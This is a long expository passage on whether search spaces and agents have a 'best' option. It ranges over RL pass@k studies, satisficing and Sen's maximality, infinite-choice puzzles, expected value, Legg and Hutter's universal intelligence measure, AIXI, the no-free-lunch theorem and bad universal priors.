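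Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original *base models* overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

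Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at producing answers it could already reach, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve. They found that the base models already gave a high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, and the resulting model stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts.

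Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, describes two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and never solved the other. Its average success rate per attempt on the two problems rose from 11% to 41%, but in 128 attempts the base model solved both problems and the trained model solved only one.

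Yang's wider results weaken the evidence for a general rule. He re-examined nine trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and tested whether the base model's lead when given many attempts was larger than chance would explain. The lead passed this test for only one of the nine, and only narrowly. The limit on answer length also mattered. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. The base model never overtook the trained one at that limit, but it did at 32,000 tokens.

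He then tested four trained models on 1,060 new problems with the longer limit and 128 attempts:

| Trained model | Lead over its base with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

Only the losses of the two smaller models were statistically clear. The 2025 paper ProRL had argued that other models failed to gain new abilities because their training was too short. Its own model was trained for much longer but still fell behind its base model, though this doesn't rule out that it learned to solve some problems that the base model could not.

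Yang found that training improved performance on hard problems on average. The losses came from the 2 to 3% of problems where the base model could find the right answer but the trained model kept giving the same wrong one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that the losses occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

Other papers make stronger claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a model's first-attempt success by 2.1 points but reduced its success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that such training does not expand what a model can do. A single result of this size is weak support for such a general claim, since Yang found many similar differences to be compatible with chance. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues mathematically that every gain in first-attempt success reduces success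 over many attempts. But its model represents training as shifting weight among a fixed set of strategies, which excludes the possibility of learning new ones.

On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on the right sequence of problems can take a model beyond the reasoning capacity of its base model. The sequence might matter because a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from, and practice on easier problems may help it start solving the hard one.

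Part of the dispute is about what "can solve" means, because whether an answer is accessible depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in ten. The base model could already produce the answer, so in one sense training only made it select that answer more often. But someone who can run 256 attempts would almost never have found the answer before training and would almost always find it afterward, so for them training widened access. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer after an astronomical number of attempts, so they test only practical numbers of attempts.

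### Efficient search and good results

How quickly an agent improves is also distinct from how good its final result is. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) studies this by comparing four methods of searching for faster versions of a program. A language model proposes changes, and the system measures the speed of each new version. Each method was tested on twelve programs, with 500 measurements and three runs per program. All four used the same language model and differed only in how they chose which version to work on next.

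After each measurement in a run, Yang and Cao recorded the best score so far. They divided the average of these scores by the final one to get the *convergence ratio*. A run that stays at 0.2 for the first half and at 0.6 for the second averages 0.4, so its ratio is 0.67. A run that reaches 0.3 immediately and never improves has a perfect ratio of 1, although its final score is half as high.

The final scores and convergence ratios had a correlation of only 0.40. This figure reflects differences between programs as well as search methods, so it doesn't by itself show that fast methods end with poor scores. On a single encryption program, however, *greedy search*, which improves many versions separately, achieved the best final score. *Beam search*, which keeps only the most promising versions at each round, improved faster and had the higher average.

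No method was the most efficient on every program, so Yang and Cao built one that shifts its measurements towards whichever versions are still improving. Over the whole run, its score averaged 0.780 of the best score reached on each program, compared with 0.718 for beam search. Choosing the best of the four original methods for each program in hindsight would have given 0.784.

On several programs, even the strongest methods eventually stopped improving. Yang and Cao suggest that the language model may have been unable to produce the kind of change needed. If so, a more efficient search through its proposals would only have reached the same plateau sooner. They did not test this explanation, and some of the programs may have been close to the fastest possible version.

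## When a search space has a best option

Asking whether a program is close to the fastest possible version assumes that a fastest version exists. The catalogue of 1,000 options has a best entry because the list is fixed, every entry has a number of points, and nothing anyone else does changes them. Other search spaces may have no best option, or several that are each best in a different sense.

### A fixed set of options

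Whether an option is optimal depends on what else the search space contains. The philosopher Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that for plans in the real world, no reasonable way of defining the space leaves a best plan. One of his examples is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to the first office is worth 10 points and delivering it to the second is worth 8. If these were the only plans, the first would be optimal. But the robot could also deliver to the second office and then recharge its battery, a plan that might be worth 13. Delivering to the first office and then recharging would be worth 15. As long as the robot can always add one more worthwhile errand, every plan can be improved, so none is optimal.

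Pollock argues that recharging can't be left out of the comparison just because it is a separate matter. He gives the case of someone who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, so two trips are better if there is time. But the two-trip plan also joins two unrelated deliveries, so a rule against joining plans would exclude it.

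A better reply is to compare only *universal plans*, which cover everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence and so leave no room for additions. Pollock considers this hopeless in practice. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings can distinguish 2^300, or about 10^90, situations, and a universal plan has to cover them all. This is a good reason to think that nobody will ever write out the best universal plan, but it doesn't show that no best plan exists. If the situations, the actions and the agent's lifetime are all finite, the number of universal plans is also finite, so at least one has the highest value. Pollock's argument is stronger against the short plans that agents actually make, since an agent can always add to them.

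An agent can also sometimes find the best plan without examining the rest. Pollock describes a game in which a player has 300 turns and a table of 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts those only one time in ten. The first press on any block earns $53 on average after costs, and a second press on the same block can't average more than $8, so the best plan is to press every button once. Pollock reports that everyone he asked saw this quickly, while none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve it.

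For larger problems, he proposes that an agent merge all the plans it has adopted into one *master plan* and compare its value with and without an addition. The agent can then tell whether it is improving its plans, but not how far they are from the best, because this method doesn't define a best.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Even a fixed, finite set may have no best option if some of the options can't be compared. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer or a musician, and on reflection she doesn't think either career is better. Her view also implies that they aren't equally good, because if they were, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and she doesn't think it would.

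The economist Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, separates two standards that usually coincide:

- An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option.
- An option is *maximal* if no other option is better than it.

If the graduate can choose between law, law with the extra £500, and music, none of the three is optimal, because music is not at least as good as law and neither version of law is at least as good as music. Music and law with the extra £500 are both maximal, but plain law is not, because law with the extra £500 is better. Gray's teaching slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, use a starker example of the same kind, in which the options are saving a human life and winning either of two sums of money.

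Perhaps the graduate does have a complete ranking and hasn't worked it out yet. If she thought for long enough, she might find that music is slightly better, which would make it the optimal career. This seems more plausible for some choices than for others, because people often remain undecided even when they have no more facts to learn. Sen's standard is useful either way. As he points out, people may have to choose before they have finished judging, and they can still avoid any option they know is worse than another.

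A finite set always has at least one maximal option, unless the ranking goes round in a circle. Someone who starts with any option and keeps moving to a better one must eventually reach an option with none better, because the set is finite and without a circle they never return to an earlier option. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete, and that it is enough for them to contain no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. He proves that his own rule for choosing, Strong Maximality, always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences meet this condition.

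Choosing maximal options has a drawback when choices come in sequence. The graduate might start with an offer from a law firm that includes the extra £500, give it up for a place in an orchestra, and then leave the orchestra for a law job without the £500. Neither option she switches to is worse than the one she gives up, but she ends up worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by remembering the offers she has turned down and refusing any option that is worse than one of them.

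The other solution is to give every option a number, since any two numbers can be compared. In the search account, an evaluation function does this. But somebody has to decide how many points of music are worth a point of income, and a different rate may make a different career optimal. If nobody decides, two agents who both choose perfectly may still disagree, one choosing music and the other the better-paid law job, with neither choice better than the other.

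### A bottle that improves for ever

A complete ranking doesn't guarantee a best option when the set is infinite. In a 1983 article, excerpted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when we should drink it. The drinker can compare any two days, but no day is the best one to open the bottle, because the wine would be better the next day. Never opening it isn't a solution either, because then nobody drinks the wine.

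A search space can lack a best option even when there is a limit to how good its options are. Suppose that option n is worth 1 − 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Their *least upper bound*, the lowest number that none of them exceeds, is 1, but they have no maximum because no option is worth 1.

By a standard theorem, some option has the highest value if the set of options is *compact* and not empty, and the evaluation function is continuous. An interval of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, like all the numbers from 0 to 10. A function is continuous if it makes no sudden jumps. For example, if x can be any number from 0 to 10 and option x is worth 1,000 − (x − 7)² points, the theorem guarantees that there is a best option, which is x = 7.

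A maximum can disappear if any part of the condition fails:

- Suppose x is worth x points. If x can be any number below 1, there is no best x, because the set leaves out its end point.
- If x can be any positive number, however large, there is again no best x, because the set is unbounded.
- Suppose a seller gets a higher price the closer she sells to midnight, but nothing at midnight itself. She has no best time to sell, because the value drops suddenly at the end.

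These conditions guarantee a best option, but a search space can have one without meeting them. For example, the curve 1,000 − (x − 7)² has its maximum at x = 7 even when x can be any real number.

Adding the missing end point can create a maximum, but it doesn't in the wine case. If the options are worth 1 − 1/n, adding one worth exactly 1 gives the set a maximum. For the wine, the natural end point is waiting for ever, which is worth zero even though every longer finite wait is better than a shorter one. The value therefore jumps at the end point, as it does for the seller at midnight.

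A more practical reply is that no drinker lives forever. If she knew which day would be her last, that would be the best day to open the bottle. Similarly, a computer with finite memory and a deadline has only finitely many possible outputs, so there is a best one under any complete ranking. But the best option now depends on the drinker's lifespan as well as on the wine, since a drinker who lives a year longer can drink better wine.

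### Doing well at every step

An agent that faces infinitely many choices can also choose correctly at every step and end up with one of the worst results. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and she has to leave if she takes infinitely many pieces.

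Satan advises Eve to consider the pieces one at a time. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, she can add piece 1 without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she will lose the Garden anyway and might as well have piece 1 too. Either way, she does better with piece 1 than without it. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden.

If Eve has to choose the whole set of pieces at once, her mistake is to assume that a good set must include every piece that would improve it. This assumption is true when there are finitely many pieces, because then a best set exists and contains all such pieces. Here there is no best set. Taking a million pieces is very good, but taking a million and one is better.

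If Eve has to decide about one piece after another, she does well if she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces. If she can't, and is sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, she has a good reason to take each piece as it comes. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then perfectly rational and loses the Garden only because she can't bind herself. Some philosophers would call her choices irrational as a whole, but Arntzenius and colleagues reject this because a person only ever faces particular decisions at particular times. If they are right, flawless judgment at every step doesn't guarantee a good result, and an agent that can bind itself may be better placed than one that can't.

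### Close enough and good enough

When the options have an upper limit but no maximum, an agent can still aim to get within a small margin of the limit. If the options are worth 1 − 1/n, any option with n of at least 100 is within 0.01 of the limit. Arntzenius and colleagues give similar advice to someone whom God offers any finite lifespan she names. If the value of a longer life levels off towards a limit, she should name a very large number. If every extra year is worth as much as the last, there is no limit to approach, and they think one can only rank the answers, with two years better than one, three better than two, and so on without end.

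The margin approach doesn't identify a single best chooser. An agent that picks option 100 and an agent that picks option 1,000 both come within 0.01 of the limit, although the second does better, and a third could do better still. The approach also depends on the scale. If we score option n as n points instead of 1 − 1/n, the order of the options stays the same, but the scores no longer have a limit. So "within 0.01 of the limit" is meaningless when we know only the order of the options.

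Herbert Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, which means taking the first option one finds that is good enough. In the catalogue, an agent might open entries at random and stop at the first one worth more than 900 points. It needs about ten openings on average, and its picks average 950.5 points, against 910 for an agent that always opens exactly ten. The satisficer does better because the openings it saves by stopping early in some searches let it continue past ten in others.

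A rule like this can be a form of optimising. When the best entry so far is worth about 900 points, one more opening adds about 5 points on average. If each opening takes effort worth 5 points to the agent, satisficing at about 900 is close to the best possible policy. *We Are Optimizers* uses the sale of a house to distinguish this from genuine satisficing. Most sellers who accept a good enough price do so because they have better uses for their time. A genuine satisficer would accept it even if the time saved were of no use to her.

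The philosopher Michael Slote defends genuine satisficing, arguing that a choice can be justified simply because it is good enough. Jitendranath, of the Paris School of Economics, argues instead that people ought to choose the best option whenever a best one is defined. It is hard to see why the seller should turn down a higher price when accepting it has no downside, so Jitendranath's view seems better for houses. But it doesn't apply to EverBetter Wine, where there is no best day to open the bottle, so even a committed optimiser needs another rule. The drinker can decide how good a wine she wants and open the bottle on the first day it is that good.

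Satisficing also suits agents who don't know all their options. The best option a person is aware of may not be the best one available. According to the philosopher Tucker, the consensus is that she may still choose it if it is good enough. On this view, a driver who has never thought of taking the train does nothing wrong by taking the fastest streets.

Satisficing can't identify a best agent, because it only separates choices that are good enough from those that aren't, and many different agents can always make good enough choices. Ranking satisficers by how high they set their standards doesn't identify one either, because there is no highest standard. A drinker who waits for a better wine always ranks above one who settles for less, but if she sets a standard that can't be met in her lifetime, she gets no wine.

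### The best way to play a game

The value of an option may also depend on what someone else does. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. No other strategy guarantees an average that high, so in this sense the equal mix is optimal.

Now suppose the opponent shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. Against this opponent, then, the equal mix isn't the best strategy. But a player who always shows paper loses every round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A player can also compromise by always showing paper in half the rounds, chosen at random, and using the equal mix in the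 others:

| Strategy | Average against the opponent who favours rock | Average against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 |
| Half paper, half equal mix | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

Every gain against the predictable opponent carries a risk four times as large against a clever one. Which of these strategies is best depends on whom the player expects to face, and the rules of the game don't determine that.

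Tic-tac-toe seems a safer example of a game with a best way to play. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, which uses games to argue that intelligence may have a ceiling, notes that tic-tac-toe has many optimal strategies and holds that nobody can play more intelligently than by following one of them. That is right if the only aim is never to lose, but strategies that never lose can differ a good deal in how often they win.

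The first player can safely open in a corner or in the centre. After a corner opening, the second player must reply in the centre to avoid defeat. After a centre opening, a reply in any corner avoids defeat. If the second player makes the first reply at random and both players otherwise play perfectly, the first player wins seven games in eight after opening in a corner and half after opening in the centre.

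The centre is the better opening against some opponents. One such opponent takes the centre if it is free, takes the middle of a side if it isn't, and plays perfectly after that. This opponent draws against the corner opening and loses to the centre opening every time. So even in a game this simple, "the best strategy" can mean the one that guarantees the best result or the one that wins most often against a particular opponent, and these may differ.

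One remedy is to average over the opponents a player might meet. Suppose some people favour rock, as above, and the rest favour scissors to the same degree. Always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 a round against the first group and loses 0.25 against the second. Always playing rock breaks even against the first group and wins 0.25 against the second. If the two groups are equally common, rock averages 0.125 and paper averages 0, so rock is better. If more than two thirds of the people favour rock, paper is better.

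Averaging produces a single best strategy here for almost any mixture of opponents, although rock and paper are equally good at exactly two thirds. The best strategy depends on the mixture, so the best player in one town may not be the best in the next. When the "opponents" are all the environments that an agent might face, the weights in the average are a *prior*, and choosing a prior is much harder than counting the players in a town.

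A similar choice arises even without an opponent. An agent that always opens the first ten entries in the catalogue will do badly if the maker has put the worst entries first, while one that opens ten at random does equally well on average however the maker arranged them. Choosing at random is the safe choice against a hostile maker, but the agent would do better to start at the beginning if a helpful maker has listed the best entries first.

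### Best in expectation and best in fact

Most choices involve uncertainty, and then the best option given what the agent knows may not be the one that turns out best. The usual standard for the former is *expected value*. For each outcome an act could have, one multiplies the value of the outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and then adds up the results:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O given A)

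Here A is the act, O ranges over its possible outcomes, U is the value of an outcome and P is its probability. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Wedgwood assumes it is broadly correct that a rational choice maximises an expectation of this general kind. Engineers use a similar standard. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) writes that an agent acts rationally when its decisions aim at the greatest success, given its limited resources and its usually partial and uncertain information.

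An agent can follow this standard and still know that it isn't choosing the best option in fact. Suppose a driver can take a main road, which takes 30 minutes, or one of two country lanes. One lane takes 20 minutes and the other is flooded and takes 90, but she has no idea which is which. A lane takes 55 minutes on average, so she should take the main road, even though she knows that one of the lanes is faster. A reckless driver who guesses the right lane arrives ten minutes before her. He chose the best option in fact, but if he guesses every day, he will spend far more time on the road than she does.

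Better information brings the two standards closer together. If the driver can find out which lane is flooded by listening to the radio for two minutes, her best option is to listen first, and her trip takes 22 minutes instead of 30. A driver without a radio who takes the main road has also made the best choice open to her. Both judged perfectly, but their trips differ by eight minutes, so results can't be used to rank agents' judgment unless the agents had the same information.

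Expected value doesn't always produce a ranking, either. Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets, A and B, whose possible prizes are $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on without limit. The larger prizes are rarer, but not rare enough to keep the expected value finite. If A turns out to be worth $8, for example, B is worth $16 with probability 3/7 and $4 with probability 4/7, an average of about $9.14. B's average also exceeds A's value in every other case, so B seems to be the better ticket. But the tickets are symmetrical, so the same reasoning shows that A is better than B. Someone who follows it will pay a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap back.

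The puzzle disappears if there is a limit to how much any outcome can be worth, because then every expected value is finite. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not impose such a limit, since it seems possible to have coherent preferences without one. A lottery that an actual organisation has to pay out has such a limit anyway.

Even with finite values, which option has the highest expected value depends on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the driver is convinced, for no good reason, that the left-hand lane is dry. If she takes it, she correctly maximises expected value by her own probabilities. A passenger who thinks the two lanes are equally likely to be flooded will say that she should have taken the main road.

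## The best agent across all environments

If the best choice depends on whose probabilities we use, one solution is to fix the probabilities in advance for every situation an agent could face. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) did this in *Universal Intelligence* to measure the intelligence of any agent, whether a person, a dog or a chess program. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. An agent called AIXI gets the highest score, which makes it the best-known candidate for a most intelligent agent.

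### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Almost any goal fits this format, because an environment can also give rewards for something like winning at chess.

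An agent's score is its expected reward in each environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−L(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over the environments, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. (Legg and Hutter write this length as K, which is unrelated to search efficiency.) Each extra bit halves the weight, so environments with short programs count far more than those with long ones. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance if a program can calculate the odds.

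Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1, so they don't have to decide separately how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second has 936. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. With a cap on the total, rewards must eventually shrink, on a schedule that depends on the environment. The decision about patience is therefore part of how the environments are weighted.

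Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it plays chess very well but fails in nearly every other environment. It ranks below a simple program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. That ranking seems right for a measure of general ability, but it doesn't help someone choose an agent for a specific task such as chess.

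There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity, and a weight of zero would add up to zero. The weights therefore have to shrink as the list of environments goes on, and someone has to decide which environments get the larger ones.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because intelligent people expect simple patterns. Most people say 10 when asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and few people would disagree.

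An agent that expects simple patterns can still do badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger gives a player a $10 note each time the player says yes, but shoots him if he says yes to the 13th note. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, for the same reason that the driver was right to avoid the country lanes.

### How AIXI works

Hutter defined AIXI in 2000, some years before the measure. On each turn, it goes through these steps:

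1. It takes every computable environment and gives it the weight 2^(−L).
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment would have produced everything observed so far, given AIXI's own actions. An environment that conflicts with the observations drops to zero.
3. It goes through every possible plan, including what to do after each possible later observation, and calculates the plan's average reward across the environments, using the new weights.
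4. It takes the first action of the best plan and starts again on the next turn.

Suppose the coin game has only two possible environments, one where both coins are fair and one where both have two heads. The program for fair coins is three bits shorter, so fair coins get eight times the weight, or 8/9 against 1/9. Guessing one head wins with probability 8/9 × 1/2 = 0.44, and guessing two wins with probability 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.33, so AIXI guesses one. If two heads then come up, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, because fair coins do this a quarter of the time and two-headed coins always do. Guessing two heads now wins with probability 0.5 and guessing one with probability 0.33, so AIXI changes its guess to two.

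AIXI gets the highest score by construction, because an agent's score is its average reward under the weights 2^(−L), and AIXI chooses the actions that maximize that average. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations.

A cap on total reward doesn't guarantee that a best agent exists. An environment could give a reward of 1 − 1/n to an agent that waits n turns, and then there is no best time to stop waiting. A later version of the measure avoids this by discounting future rewards on a fixed schedule. If there are also only finitely many actions and observations on each turn, a best policy exists for any choice of weights. For example, under such a schedule there is a best day to drink EverBetter Wine, provided there is a limit to how good the wine can get.

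AIXI searches through every plan, without filtering any out, in every environment that fits the evidence. No computer could carry out this search. As a definition of perfect choice, though, AIXI seems to provide a single agent that is best for every problem, which a catalogue of scored options couldn't do.

### No free lunch

If we weighted finitely many problems equally, which looks fairer than giving simple environments more weight, no search method would be better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 with their *no-free-lunch theorem*, which applies to a finite set of options that each have one of finitely many values. Averaged evenly over every possible way of assigning values to the options, any two search methods that never examine an option twice perform equally well after examining the same number of options.

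Suppose, for example, that three options are each worth 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign the values. A searcher who examines two of the options finds a 1 in six of the eight cases. It doesn't help her to use the first value to choose the second option, say by examining the first option's neighbour if it was worth 1 and the option furthest away if it wasn't. Whatever she has seen, an unexamined option is worth 1 in exactly half of the remaining cases. As in Newell and Simon's case of randomly scattered solutions, one searcher can do better than another only by luck.

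The writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel have used this idea to argue against the possibility of a general superintelligence. They claim that a mind can become very good at some tasks only by becoming worse at others. Kelly adds that engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once, so he expects specialised minds to outperform one built for everything.

The usual reply is that our world is not an even sample of all possible functions. Nearly all possible functions have no pattern. If each of the 1,000 options in the catalogue is either good or bad, there are 2^1000 possible catalogues but fewer than 2^900 programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one catalogue in 2^100 (about 10^30) can be generated by a program that short. Many real problems, by contrast, have the smoothness that Ashby thought common in nature.

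I think the reply succeeds. If the theorem ruled out a superintelligence, it would also rule out a person who solves more problems than a flatworm, since the two perform equally well when averaged over all functions. Kelly's point about specialists is more plausible, because a machine with limited resources often has to trade one ability for another. But that trade-off doesn't follow from the theorem, and a general agent can use a specialist as a tool, as a mathematician uses a calculator.

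Legg and Hutter give the same reply to a critic who used the theorem against their measure. They say the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments evenly. But AIXI is best only under an uneven weighting, so whether it is the most intelligent agent depends on whether that weighting is the right one.

### Two environments that reward opposite acts

An example that Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, takes from Hutter shows how much can depend on the weights. There are two environments and two buttons. In environment A, pressing the left button brings a reward of 1 on every turn forever, and pressing the right one brings 0 forever. In environment B it is the other way round. The first press settles everything, and nothing tells the agent beforehand which environment it is in. If we rescale the total reward so that the best possible is 1, the scores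 are as follows:

| Agent | A has weight 0.9, B has 0.1 | A has weight 0.1, B has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Presses right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent that presses left is the most intelligent under the first weighting and the least intelligent under the second, though neither agent has changed. An AIXI that used the first weighting would press left, and someone who scored it with the second would rate it as less intelligent than an agent that chose by flipping a coin.

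The weights matter so much in the original case because the agent can't learn by trying. They matter much less if it can correct its mistakes. Suppose each press affects only the reward for that turn, and the agent has 100 turns. An agent that starts with the left button, and switches if it gets nothing, scores 100 out of 100 in A and 99 in B. Its average score per turn is nearly perfect under both weightings, at 0.999 under the first and 0.991 under the second.

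The weights depend on program length, which in turn depends on the language the program is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, each with its own code. If the program for A is three bits shorter than the program for B on one machine, the weights are about 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B. On another machine, the program for B could be three bits shorter, which would reverse the weights and change which button an intelligent agent presses.

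The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. A translator of 100 bits is negligible beside a program of a billion bits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100.

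An agent that only has to predict a sequence soon corrects a bad set of weights as it sees more data, and switching machines adds only a limited number of errors. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

### A prior that makes AIXI obey

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be arbitrarily large. One of their constructions, the *dogmatic prior*, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however poor.

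In the coin game with fair coins, for example, a player who guesses "no heads" in every round wins a quarter of the time, although guessing one head would win half the time. To make AIXI play like this, we give a weight of 0.9 to environments that behave normally as long as the agent guesses "no heads", but pay nothing ever again once it guesses anything else. The other 0.1 goes to the usual mixture of environments. If AIXI obeys, it expects about 0.25 a round. If it disobeys, it expects at most

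0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

So AIXI obeys. Even after a million rounds, the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, because the normal and punishing environments look the same to an agent that has always obeyed. AIXI will disobey only if its expected reward from obeying falls to 0.1 or less.

AIXI's reasoning here is correct, because guessing one head is a terrible gamble according to its own weights. Leike and Hutter give a similar case in which AIXI predicts a sequence of binary digits and is right only a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. However, the threat fails against an AIXI that values only the next reward, because it gives no weight to punishment after that.

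The other construction, the *indifference prior*, makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Every program on the chosen machine begins with a string of digits that scrambles the agent's actions, one digit for each turn of its life. Averaged over all the strings, the actions make no difference to what happens, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. This machine is artificial because it has to be designed for a particular lifespan and stops working on an agent that lives longer.

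Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI with a bad enough prior can have a Legg and Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum, as measured with any other universal prior. They also conclude that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the prior is chosen to suit it. So although the measure has a maximum for each prior, no agent reaches the maximum for all of them.

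### Agents that no other agent dominates

A definition of the best agent without weights would avoid these problems. The obvious candidate is *Pareto optimality*, a standard from economics. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this standard whatever its prior, which seemed like an objective point in its favour.

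Leike and Hutter proved that if the class contains all computable environments, every agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents behave differently, there is some history after which they take different actions. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that takes the first agent's action and no reward to the rest. The first agent does better there, so the second can't be at least as good in every environment. The same construction works for any such pair, so no agent dominates another.

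In Sen's terms, every agent is maximal and none is optimal. The two buttons show this on a small scale, since pressing left is better in A and pressing right is better in B. We can make the standard stricter by leaving out some environments, especially those that exist only to reward one agent's peculiar behaviour, but this is still a choice of weights, because leaving out an environment gives it a weight of zero.

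### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would naturally write a programming language in which the shortest programs describe worlds that punish every guess except "no heads". One reply to Leike and Hutter is that AIXI should use a more natural language. They agree that such a language is unnatural, but "natural" is difficult to define.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to determine which machines are natural. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with a higher probability of moves that need only a short translator. If the process settled down, the natural machines would be the ones on which it spent most of its time, but he found that it never settles down.

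Another idea is to start from a familiar machine and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. This leaves open which machine to start from. It also may not exclude the dogmatic prior, because running ordinary programs on the machine that produces it takes only about log2(1/ε) extra bits, where ε is the reward below which AIXI stops following the dogma. When ε is 0.1, that is four bits. The translator in the other direction has to contain the dogma, but the dogma can be as short as "always guess no heads".

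One could also choose the weights symmetrically, so that an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. In the two-button case, this gives A and B equal weight, and all three agents score 0.5. This is sensible, since nothing in the problem favours either button. But symmetry doesn't determine the weights of two environments that aren't mirror images of each other.

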